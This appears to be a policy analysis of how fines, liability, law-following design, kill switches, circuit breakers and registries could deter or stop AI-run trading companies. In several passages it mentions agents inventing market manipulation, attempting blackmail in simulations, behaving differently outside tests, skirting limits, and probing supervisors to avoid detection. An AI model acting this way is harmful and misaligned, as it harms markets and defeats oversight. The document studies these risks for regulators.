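Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other, in which people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the simplest version of this model. Someone who is indifferent to risk will break the rule if g > p × f, where g is the gain, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the offender, and f is the fine, which cannot exceed what the offender has.

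### A $10 million scheme

Suppose a scheme would earn a company $10 million, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of catching it. To deter the company, the fine has to be more than $50 million, because a one-in-five chance of paying $50 million is an expected loss of $10 million, which only cancels the gain. At $60 million the expected loss is $12 million, so a company that could pay should not go ahead with the scheme.

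Now suppose the company pays out its profits as it earns them and holds only $2 million. Its expected loss is a fifth of that, or $0.4 million. Raising the fine to $600 million would not increase that loss. Better detection would not deter it either, because even if the company were certain to lose its $2 million, it would already have passed $10 million to its owner.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what a court could order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from that of offenders nobody can catch. A memberless company with a hidden founder may be both judgment-proof and impossible to catch.

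Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a state should use prison only after a fine has taken everything the offender has, because prison is expensive. Software cannot go to prison, so if no person behind it is guilty, the state has no further penalty after the fine.

The table keeps the fine at $60 million and changes the other conditions.

| Conditions | Expected loss | Is the scheme still worth it? |
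|---|---|---|
| Company holds $2 million and pays out its profits | $0.4 million | Yes |
| Profits frozen until any investigation ends | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Required capital of $20 million, profits paid out | $4 million | Yes |
| Profits frozen, and a 90% chance of detection | $10.8 million | No |
| Profits frozen, and required capital of $45 million | $11 million | No |
| Owner liable for the whole fine and able to pay it | $12 million | No |

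Freezing payouts has little effect on its own, but it allows detection to deter misconduct again. With $12 million at stake, the scheme stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 83%. A freeze would therefore work best against misconduct that exchanges nearly always detect. It would also delay payouts to honest owners.

Capital requirements have to be very large to deter a scheme like this one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that they also exclude some businesses that would do more good than harm. A $45 million minimum would rule out almost every AI-run online shop. Linking the minimum to how much a company trades and borrows would make more sense. The rule would also have to subtract debts from assets, as Delaware's draft does. Otherwise a company could borrow against its capital and pay the loan out to its owner.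 A lender with security over the assets would then be paid before any victim.

Making the owner liable has the largest effect, if the owner has money. Shavell adds that liability reduces risk only if the owner can influence what the company does. An owner who never looks at the trades can still influence them by choosing the agent and setting its limits. Unlimited liability would discourage many honest investors, so a legislature might prefer to reclaim only what the owner took out of the company. In this example, that has the same effect as freezing the profits.

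### What insurance adds

Insurance would not change the sum for a deliberate scheme, because policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. It could do more about accidents.

Suppose an honest company with $2 million has a 1% chance each year that its agent will accidentally cause losses of $50 million. Without insurance, the company can pay no more than its $2 million, so its expected bill is $20,000 a year. A $100,000 safeguard that halved the risk would save the company $10,000, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Full insurance would cost about $500,000 a year. If the insurer halved the premium for companies with the safeguard, the company would save $250,000 on the premium and would buy the safeguard.

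The company would be unlikely to buy this insurance voluntarily, because all but $20,000 of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. The law would therefore have to require it.

Compulsory insurance can also backfire. Shavell shows that if insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, those customers may take less care than they would with their own money at risk. An insurer could read an AI agent's logs more easily than it could watch a trading floor, but it would have to check again whenever the company changed models.

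### Whose intention counts

So far the example has assumed that the authorities can prove an offence. For many rules on manipulation, that means showing what somebody intended.

| Rule | State of mind the authority must prove |
|---|---|
| US securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, though most appeal courts accept recklessness |
| US futures: fraud and manipulative schemes | Intent or recklessness |
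| US futures: spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |
| EU and UK market manipulation, civil cases | No intent to mislead, but the purpose of an order can decide whether it was a false signal |
| EU and UK market manipulation, criminal cases | Usually intent |

Using a program does not protect a trader who designed it to cheat. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with trading software. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would work like a decoy, and those instructions showed his intent.

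A company has no mind, so courts usually treat what certain people knew as the company's own knowledge. In the *Meridian* case of 1995, a company's investment manager in Hong Kong had used its money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand firm without telling the board. The Privy Council in London held that the company knew what the manager knew. Otherwise companies could have avoided the duty to disclose large shareholdings by not telling their boards about them.

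Courts have also examined what the people behind a program knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and believed, because the software could only do what it was programmed to do.

That approach is less useful when an agent works out a strategy for itself. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by David Byrd in which trading agents developed pump-and-dump strategies (driving a price up and then selling) without being asked. An owner who had told such an agent only to make money could plead lack of intent, the defence LoPucki foresaw for founders. Adding together what several employees knew would not help if none of them knew about the strategy.

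US futures law makes a company responsible for the acts of any "agent, or other person" working for it. The wording seems to imply that the agent is a person, and a court would still have to decide what a piece of software intended. Where the law accepts recklessness in place of intent, proving recklessness is a better option, at least against an owner who had ignored an exchange's warnings.

Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability all work poorly for automated trading, partly because a small error can cause enormous losses in linked markets. Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that US law cannot reliably deter manipulation by learning programs as long as it depends on intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also concludes that the legal concept of intent cannot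 simply be applied to AI systems, and that legislators may need to change the law.

### Liability without a guilty mind

Under strict liability, a company would pay for prohibited harm regardless of what anyone knew or intended. Polinsky and Shavell note that this makes cases simpler, because an authority has to prove only the harm. But almost every trade in a market leaves somebody worse off, so legislators would have to define which losses count. A careful firm could also be ruined by one small mistake, which was part of Yadav's objection.

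A negligence rule would punish the company only if it had failed to take reasonable care over its agent. Regulators already use something similar for human error. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million for weak controls, without having to show that anyone had meant to disturb the market.

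A negligence rule can also deter a company with little money more than strict liability does. Suppose a company with $2 million runs an agent that has a 10% chance of causing losses of $50 million, and controls costing $180,000 would reduce the chance to 2%. Under strict liability, the company can lose no more than its $2 million, so the controls reduce its expected liability by only about $160,000, which is less than they cost. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing if it has the controls and a court accepts them as reasonable care, so buying them removes its entire expected liability of $200,000.

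- **Strict liability.** The controls reduce the company's expected payment from $200,000 to $40,000. That saves $160,000, which is less than they cost, so the company does without them.
- **Negligence.** A company with the controls owes nothing, so it saves the full $200,000 and buys them.

This is Shavell's result, though it does not hold in every model. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care when precautions cost money. If the controls cost $300,000, this company would not buy them under either rule, even though they would prevent $4 million of expected losses.

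Authorities could instead judge trades by their effect. This might catch learning programs that keep prices high without agreeing to, as in the collusion experiments. But it could also catch a pension fund that pushes bond prices down by selling a lot of bonds for good reasons. EU law partly solves this by treating orders that send false signals as manipulation unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and compliance with accepted market practice. An AI-run company would need good logs to defend itself, as it would under Delaware's proposed presumption of intent.

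For licensed firms, a negligence rule combined with a duty to explain suspicious orders seems most workable. It makes misconduct easier to prove without punishing every honest mistake, but a company that has paid out all its profits may still be unable to pay a penalty.

### Whether an agent responds to a fine

Deterrence theory is based on the assumption that someone weighs the likely penalty against the gain from breaking a rule. When a human owner reads the rules and chooses an AI agent accordingly, the owner does this weighing and the theory applies as usual. It is harder to tell whether penalties deter an agent that makes the decisions alone.

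Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, for example by trying another tool when one is slow. A fine that reduces an agent's chance of reaching its goal should therefore change its behaviour, as long as the agent knows about the fine. They built a simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal penalties.

LoPucki is more pessimistic, arguing that software would pursue its own survival only as a means to some other goal. A penalty might deter it from one method but never from the goal. That may be enough for a market regulator, because making money is legal and the regulator only needs the agent to stop manipulating the market to do so.

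There is little evidence on whether penalties deter an organisation run by AI. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models chose much as economic theory predicts, and other work that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable. In one set of tests, the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic situations. Today's models are far more capable, so the low score is a poor guide to how they would perform. The vending-machine tests also leave the question open, because the "management" to which agents could report price-fixing never punished anyone. It would be useful to repeat those tests with fines of different sizes and different chances of detection.

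An agent that responds to fines may still respond in the wrong way. Suppose an owner tells it to protect the company's money. It could avoid manipulating the market, or it could manipulate the market and send the profits to the owner every evening. Under the rules in the first row of the table, the second plan is better, and a more capable agent is more likely to notice this.

An AI agent that can be copied could evade penalties even more easily. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a public that always blames Anna, even for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop Betty. If the twins want the same things, Anna can give Betty all her money before a court takes it. Two companies run by copies of one agent could move money between them in the same way. LoPucki notes that Delaware would register the second company within an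 hour for $1,000.

American law lets creditors reverse a transfer that a debtor made to keep money from them, which raises the problem of intent again. They can also reverse a transfer regardless of intent if the debtor made it for less than fair value and it left the debtor unable to pay its debts. Either way, the money has to be somewhere a court can reach. An investigator would also have to discover that the two companies were connected, which is another reason to record which agent runs each company.

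### Agents that refuse to break the law

How much money a company had would matter less if its agent would not break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law. The paper concerns agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and so could also commit crimes as well as those experts can.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal borrows from the law of agency. An employee whose boss orders a fraud has a duty to refuse and is liable for going ahead. An AI agent would likewise have to refuse illegal instructions, even when obeying them would benefit its owner. For example, a trading agent might refuse to place any order that it planned to cancel. The agent can follow that rule more easily than an outsider can enforce it, because the agent forms its plan before it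 places the order.

The main technical objection is that developers cannot yet make agents obey reliably. Arbel and colleagues point to simulations in which leading models attempted blackmail when their goals conflicted, although nobody had trained them to. An agent might also obey the law in tests and behave differently when trading.

An agent could also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around laws against market manipulation. The Qwen agent did something similar on a small scale when it reached its email limit and sent invoices instead.

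Critics also ask which laws an agent should obey. One objection in the discussion under *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum post, was that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The reply was that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. The post itself did not propose that AI should follow every law. If an agent traded in several countries, somebody would have to choose which rules it followed, because they can conflict.

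The proposal is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, but LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they agreed, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their article only a first step. Waiting also has risks. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them safe, and notes that society has not done so.

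Law-following agents would help most when the owner wants to obey the law but cannot supervise every trade. A dishonest owner could train an open-weight model to ignore the rules. Brokers could refuse agents that had not passed an approved test, but they would need a way to confirm that the agent placing the orders was the one that had passed.

### Taking away the licence, or the company

The threat of losing a licence can deter a firm that holds little cash, because the firm can't pay out profits it has not yet earned, as it can with past profits. If a licence will bring in $60 million over the coming years, a one-in-five chance of losing it is an expected loss of $12 million, which is more than the $10 million the scheme would earn. The threat does not deter an organisation that never had a licence, and does very little to deter one that plans to make a single large profit and close.

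A court or a state can dissolve a company, but the software that ran it can keep operating through another one. British courts can ban a person from acting as a company director for up to 15 years, but they have no similar order for software. To enforce one, they would need a reliable way to recognise the software when it reappeared.

Sanctions are therefore only slightly less likely to deter a regulated firm when AI runs its operations, because the firm still has capital, a licence and managers who fear for their careers. They are much less likely to deter a thinly funded company that an agent runs for an owner, unless the law can reach the owner's money. A fine on a memberless company or unregistered software takes only what the authorities can seize at the time.

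### Closing a company that nobody runs

Winding up means collecting what a failed company owns, paying its creditors in order and ending its contracts. The law already has ways to do this without the company's help. In the United States, unpaid creditors can force a company into bankruptcy, and a trustee takes over its property. Under the model LLC statute, a court can appoint someone to wind up a company that has no members.

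The trustee would then need to know what the company owned and owed. Managers normally hand over the records and answer creditors' questions under oath. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, its new chief executive, John Ray, found no trustworthy accounts. Within a day of the bankruptcy filing, someone moved hundreds of millions of dollars of cryptocurrency out of the exchange. Former executives later pleaded guilty and testified about where customers' money had gone, but a memberless company would have no executives to testify.

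An AI agent that had kept a full log might be a better source of information than a frightened executive, but the trustee could easily lose the agent. Freezing the company's accounts would also stop payments for the agent's computing, and the agent might shut down while holding the only list of the company's trades and the only keys to its money. The trustee would have to preserve the agent's memory while cutting off its ability to trade. An AI-run company that borrowed heavily could be required to leave copies of its keys and a daily list of its positions with an independent custodian.

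Much of the danger to markets would arise before a trustee took over. Banks that have lent against shares or signed derivatives contracts can usually sell the collateral and end the contracts as soon as a customer fails to pay. They do not need a manager's cooperation, so this part of a winding up would work much the same on an AI-run company as on any other. When several banks sell together, prices can fall sharply, even if a person is in charge of the company. Archegos asked its banks to hold off while it sold its positions gradually, but they failed to agree.

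A lack of human managers hinders winding up a company less than it hinders punishing one, because a court can appoint someone to do the managers' job. It hinders winding up most where the software itself holds the cryptographic keys to the company's assets. Where brokers or banks hold the assets, the losses that spread to others will depend more on how much the company borrowed than on whether anyone was running it.

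## Whether supervisors can see trouble and stop it in time

Fines, lawsuits and trustees come after the damage. Limiting losses while they are still growing requires stopping orders before they reach the market. An order for US shares passes through several controls that can stop it, and most of them work even if nobody knows who or what decided to trade.

### The controls an order meets

A customer's order goes first to a broker. Some brokers used to let large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, banned this in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the market access rule. To show the danger, the SEC imagined a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for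 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, although it can share some of them with another registered broker, and its chief executive must certify them every year. A broker can set a $5 million limit for an AI-run company without understanding the company's software. But FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that examiners found some firms with no pre-trade order limits at all.

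The firm sending the orders may also have a kill switch, which EU rules have required since 2018 for investment firms that trade with algorithms. These firms must be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange immediately, and must know which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so the firm may still have a large position to sell.

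Exchanges use price bands to block trades at prices too far from a share's recent price. For most large US companies, the limit is 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The last control is the market-wide circuit breaker. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, gives three thresholds, measured as a fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close:

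- **7%:** all US share trading stops for 15 minutes.
- **13%:** trading stops for another 15 minutes.
- **20%:** the market closes for the day.

The first two do not apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. Market-wide halts are rare, but they occurred on four days in March 2020, according to TD Ameritrade.

Investigators can reconstruct a crash using the consolidated audit trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build it, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Brokers report the next morning, which is too late for the data to help stop a crash. The database does not cover futures or cryptocurrency.

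### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a fund company had decided to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that tried to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

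| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling in an already nervous market. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for the futures are below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses futures trading. |
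| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes after five seconds. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. |
| 3:08 | Most prices are close to normal. |

Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, who usually hold a position only briefly, were passing the same contracts back and forth, which added to the volume and allowed the program to sell faster. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. But the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the fund company wanted to sell. The market broke down although most of its participants were behaving normally, which is the kind of failure Allen worries about.

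The five-second pause seems to have stopped the fall in futures without anyone needing to know who was selling. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' conclusion that a pause gives people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. Individual shares had no such pause. Some traded for less than a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%.

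Regulators fixed much of this. The SEC and the exchanges first introduced pauses for individual shares, then replaced them with the price bands. The SEC also approved the lower market-wide thresholds, which replaced the old ones of 10%, 20% and 30% in 2013. The S&P 500 was briefly down more than 8% during the flash crash, so today's rules would have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes.

Investigators took much longer to find out what had happened. The CFTC and the SEC published their findings on 30 September, almost five months later. Prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Navinder Sarao, who had been spoofing the same futures from his parents' house in London.

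### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that did not track whether orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) said the system sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Courthouse News reported that by the time the system stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

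The market access rule had already been in force for a year. Knight had financial limits, but it had not linked the account that received the shares to the automatic checks on its total exposure. The market-wide circuit breaker did not help either, because Knight was buying and selling similar amounts and the index barely moved.

Human oversight did not help Knight much. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem then made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

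A group of investors saved Knight Capital from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule and made it hire an independent consultant. In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter rules on testing computer systems, but these apply to exchanges and other market infrastructure rather than to most brokers. In 2025 it withdrew a proposal to extend them to large brokers.

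An AI agent would probably have read all 97 emails within seconds. But if an AI-run trader's own agent has failed, the trader may have nobody else to notice the failure. A limit is therefore most reliable outside the organisation, at a broker whose systems do not depend on the same agent.

### When stopping makes things worse

On the day of the flash crash, many trading firms had safety thresholds that made their systems pull back when prices moved too much. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported that these thresholds led many firms to withhold orders that others needed to trade against. This protected each firm but left the market with too few buyers. Cyber defence has a similar problem. In a foreword to *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, Bryan Zhang notes that measures protecting one institution can spread disruption when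 many take them at once.

Pausing trading in single shares can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times across 471 shares and funds. An exchange-traded fund should be worth about as much as the shares it holds, but traders found it hard to value some funds while shares they held were not trading. Several funds fell much further than their holdings.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016 the country introduced a 15-minute trading pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the rule's fourth day, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the market closed, and the fall reached 7% within a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

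The American thresholds are further apart, which leaves more room for prices to settle between them. But AI agents would know where the thresholds were and could react to them faster than Chinese investors did. An exchange could make such reactions harder by slightly varying the length of each pause. Keeping the thresholds secret would be riskier, because honest traders also need to know when they may be unable to sell.

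### What AI-run organisations would change

A broker's limits apply only to the orders it handles. If an AI agent runs 20 companies, each with an account at a different broker and a limit of $50 million, it can trade $1 billion without exceeding any limit. It could also trade futures, shares and cryptocurrency at the same time, and of these the American audit trail covers only shares. Large human-run firms can do the same, but a shared name usually connects their accounts.

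Many cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and they have no shared circuit breaker, so if one exchange pauses trading, its customers can keep selling on another. On 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, these exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money. The damage to the wider financial system was small, partly because banks had lent little against those positions.

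Share markets are now extending their hours as well. In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, partly to compete with digital-asset platforms, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026). The SEC has also approved overnight price bands. In a filing under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' agreement on price bands, both overnight trading and the new bands were expected to start on 6 December 2026, but neither was a condition of the other. The bands would apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*, which appears to leave early-morning and evening trading without them. A trading agent works equally well at any hour, but overnight there may be fewer buyers and fewer staff to notice a problem.

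AI agents may also change faster than anyone inspects them. Under the market access rule, a broker must review its controls at least once a year. METR reported that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, the length will grow about tenfold between annual reviews. Brokers would do better to repeat the review whenever a customer changes its model or gives its agent new powers, but they would have to rely on the customer to tell them.

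A broker can carry out an emergency stop without calling anyone at the organisation. Having no person to call matters more afterwards, when somebody has to decide how to sell what the organisation holds without pushing prices down further.

### Faster controls, and who would run them

Benedict and others have proposed new controls because they think the existing ones are too slow or depend too much on people. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design published in November 2026, would check an agent's actions before they take effect.

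| Proposal | Who would operate it | What it needs to know | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch for regulators | A market authority, probably through brokers and exchanges | Which accounts belong to the organisation, and whether its trading is harmful | The authority stops the wrong trader or leaves trades half finished, or a hacker gets control |
| Public audit records | The organisation keeps them and anyone can read them | Every trade, and who is behind it | The records are false, or rivals use them to trade against the organisation |
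| Legal rules written into code | Developers, brokers or a blockchain program | A definition of the banned conduct that software can test | The code contains a mistake, or an agent finds conduct it does not cover |
| Supervised trials | A regulator or state agency | How the agent behaves under stress and among other agents | The agent behaves differently in the trial, or the trial is too small |
| Market-wide stop for faulty AI | A central bank, market regulator or exchange | That a model is faulty and, for a selective stop, which orders come from it | The stop removes too many buyers |
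| AI agents for supervisors | The regulator | Accurate data from every market involved | There are too many false alarms, or traders learn to avoid detection |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | An independent registry, the organisations themselves and the operators of shared systems | Who is responsible for each agent and what it may do | Agents stay outside it, or their limits are badly written |

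If a regulator's kill switch for an AI-run organisation were part of the organisation's own software, the regulator would depend on the organisation to install and maintain it. Brokers and exchanges can already block orders, and EU exchanges must be able to suspend a member when a regulator asks. A regulator could use these controls, but it would first have to find out which accounts to block, which is the difficult part.

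Stopping a trader completely can also increase its losses. Suppose an agent buys $500 million of shares and plans to sell futures to protect itself against a fall. If the regulator stops it between the two steps, a 3% fall in the market costs it $15 million, which its lender may have to absorb. A better switch would cancel the agent's open orders but still allow trades that reduce its risk.

Complete public records would help researchers and lenders, but they would also let rivals take advantage of a trader that had to sell a large holding, by selling first and buying back more cheaply afterwards. Regulators could receive the records immediately and the public a few weeks later. The delay would remove most of the danger, but it would also prevent outsiders from warning anyone in time.

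Rules written in code work well for limiting how many contracts an agent can hold. They work much less well for banning misleading orders, because whether an order is misleading depends on what the trader intended. A program could instead make every order stay open for at least a second, which would make some spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) riskier. But this would also cost honest traders money, because they often cancel orders quickly when the price moves. Rules built into the AI models themselves might handle unclear cases better, but would be harder for an inspector to check.

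A supervised trial scheme like Delaware's could show whether one agent keeps proper records or exceeds its limits. To show what happens when 5,000 companies use that agent, the scheme would also have to simulate those companies operating at the same time.

**A stop for faulty AI.** Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* describes a market-wide stop that the Bank is considering. If it applied to everyone, authorities would not have to know which orders came from AI. But ordinary circuit breakers already halt trading for everyone when prices fall far enough, so the new stop would add to them only if it acted earlier or covered markets that have no circuit breakers.

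A selective stop would require every order to be labelled with the model that produced it. EU firms already record which algorithm made each trading decision, but each firm uses its own codes, so the codes do not show that 50 firms are using the same model. Even with good labels, the stop could remove many traders at once, as happened in the flash crash. In a market with $10 million of buy orders at every step of 0.1% below the current price, a $100 million sale would lower the price by 1%. If agents using the faulty model had placed 60% of those orders and the stop removed them all, the same sale would lower the price by 2.5%. A short pause for everyone seems safer unless agents using the faulty model are clearly doing most of the selling.

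### AI agents for supervisors

Britain's FCA is beginning to use AI in some of its own work. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, using a billion rows of data a day, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The FCA's 2026/27 programme also includes using generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort information from firms. The FCA regulates about 35,500 firms and expects to take on anti-money-laundering supervision of roughly 60,000 more businesses, so it cannot rely on hiring alone.

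An agent could be particularly useful for finding connections between accounts. If 20 companies at different brokers always changed their orders within the same few milliseconds, an agent might detect the pattern in minutes, while an investigator would take months. The pattern might mean that one owner controlled all 20 companies, or that 20 unrelated companies had bought the same trading agent. An investigator would need to know which it was before accusing anyone, but either would be a useful warning for market stability.

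An agent that checked a billion rows a day and wrongly flagged only one in a million would still raise 1,000 false alarms a day. If each took an hour to check, the FCA would need 125 investigators working eight-hour days. It would be tempted to let the agent dismiss most of the alarms itself, and staff might then stop questioning the agent's decisions, as the FSB warns can happen in banks.

The supervisor's agent would also depend on what firms reported. Software at the FCA could not have found misconduct in trades that Sigma had reported wrongly. A trading agent could make small trades to learn which patterns led to enquiries. Supervisors could reduce this risk by changing their methods often and not revealing what had prompted an enquiry.

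The FCA's plans concern monitoring, which does not in itself give a supervisor the authority to stop a problem. It would be reasonable to let a supervisor's agent ask an exchange to pause trading for a few seconds, since the five-second pause in 2010 did little apparent harm. Letting the agent freeze a company's assets on its judgement alone would be much harder to justify, because a mistake could ruin an honest business before anyone corrected it.

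### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The most detailed of these proposals comes from Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that existing technical systems can confirm that an agent has permission to use a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for it or what legal authority it has. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would supply this information and enforce the agent's limits:

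1. A registry that is independent of AI companies and their customers records each agent and connects it to an identified legal person. The public entry contains no name, but the registrar knows who it is.
2. The person responsible writes the agent's limits in a contract or policy that software can read. A trading agent might have a daily limit of $5 million and a list of approved brokers.
3. A program called a legal interlock compares each action with those limits before it takes effect. It can allow or refuse the action, pass the question to a central system that holds the agent's legal records, or ask a person to decide.
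4. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents digital proof of its authority, which the other side checks against the registry's records.
5. Each side reports which rules it applied. A shared system compares the reports and looks for suspicious patterns across many agents.

Referring a decision to a person is similar to the FSB's approval triggers, except that a separate program determines when to refer it, so the agent cannot skip this step.

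The architecture also includes a "legal kill switch". If an agent breaks its limits, or a binding authority orders it to stop, the system cancels the agent's legal authority and that of every agent working under it. Other participants then refuse to deal with those agents or accept their orders, so the switch does not require the agents to cooperate or their software to stop running.

Cancellation would not always stop the agent immediately, because a broker that had not yet received it could keep accepting orders until the agent's digital proof expired. If the proof lasted ten minutes and the agent lost money at Knight's rate, it could lose another $100 million. Proofs that expired sooner would reduce the danger, but agents would have to renew them more often and might have to stop trading whenever the renewal system failed.

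Blycha and colleagues also consider agents that destabilise a market together. They would limit how fast and how much each agent could trade, and rely on exchanges' circuit breakers to pause trading. The architecture would provide the legal authority for the pause and a record of it. But individual limits do not stop many agents from making the same trade at once. A thousand agents, each allowed to sell $1 million, could still sell $1 billion at the same moment. The shared system might detect this, but for most actions it compares reports only afterwards, and it would have less information if the parties had chosen to encrypt the details.

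The registry would not accept an agent that acted only for itself, because each agent must have a clear owner. That seems to rule out software with no legal entity. A memberless LLC is harder to exclude, because the company itself could be named as the agent's owner. Unless the registry also required a human behind each company, it could give an ownerless company an official entry.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poorly written limits can do more harm than good, and that people can run an unregistered copy of an open-weight model on their own computers. They have not yet published measurements of the delay the checks would add. That delay could decide whether the design is practical for trading, where even a few milliseconds can matter. Simulations comparing the design with existing controls are under way on a supercomputer. Until the results appear, the architecture is best treated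 as a detailed plan for registration and revocation, with little evidence that it would prevent a crash.

A regulator could require brokers to accept orders only from registered agents and to check for cancellations every few seconds. This part of the plan could work without the legal contracts that software can read, which could come later, starting with simple numerical limits.

### How exposed each function is

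In share and futures markets, trading halts are the function in this section that AI-run organisations are least likely to weaken, because a circuit breaker stops trading no matter who is selling. Stopping a single AI-run organisation is harder, because it may have many accounts. In cryptocurrency markets without an intermediary, there may be nobody with the power to stop it.

Surveillance is more vulnerable because trading records are split between markets and often arrive too late to prevent losses. Exchanges can still see the orders, and AI may help regulators connect them. Regulators would gain a lot from a real-time feed covering both shares and futures, even if it included only the largest positions.

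Prudential supervision is the most exposed regulatory function. Just before the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's accounts would have shown a supervisor a solvent firm. Forty-five minutes after the open, Knight had more than $6 billion of positions it did not want. An AI-run bank or broker could change its risks just as quickly, so its supervisor would need automatic limits and frequent position reports as well as periodic inspections. If an AI-run company had no financial licence, bank supervisors could make its lenders set one combined limit for all companies under the same control, if the lenders could identify those companies.
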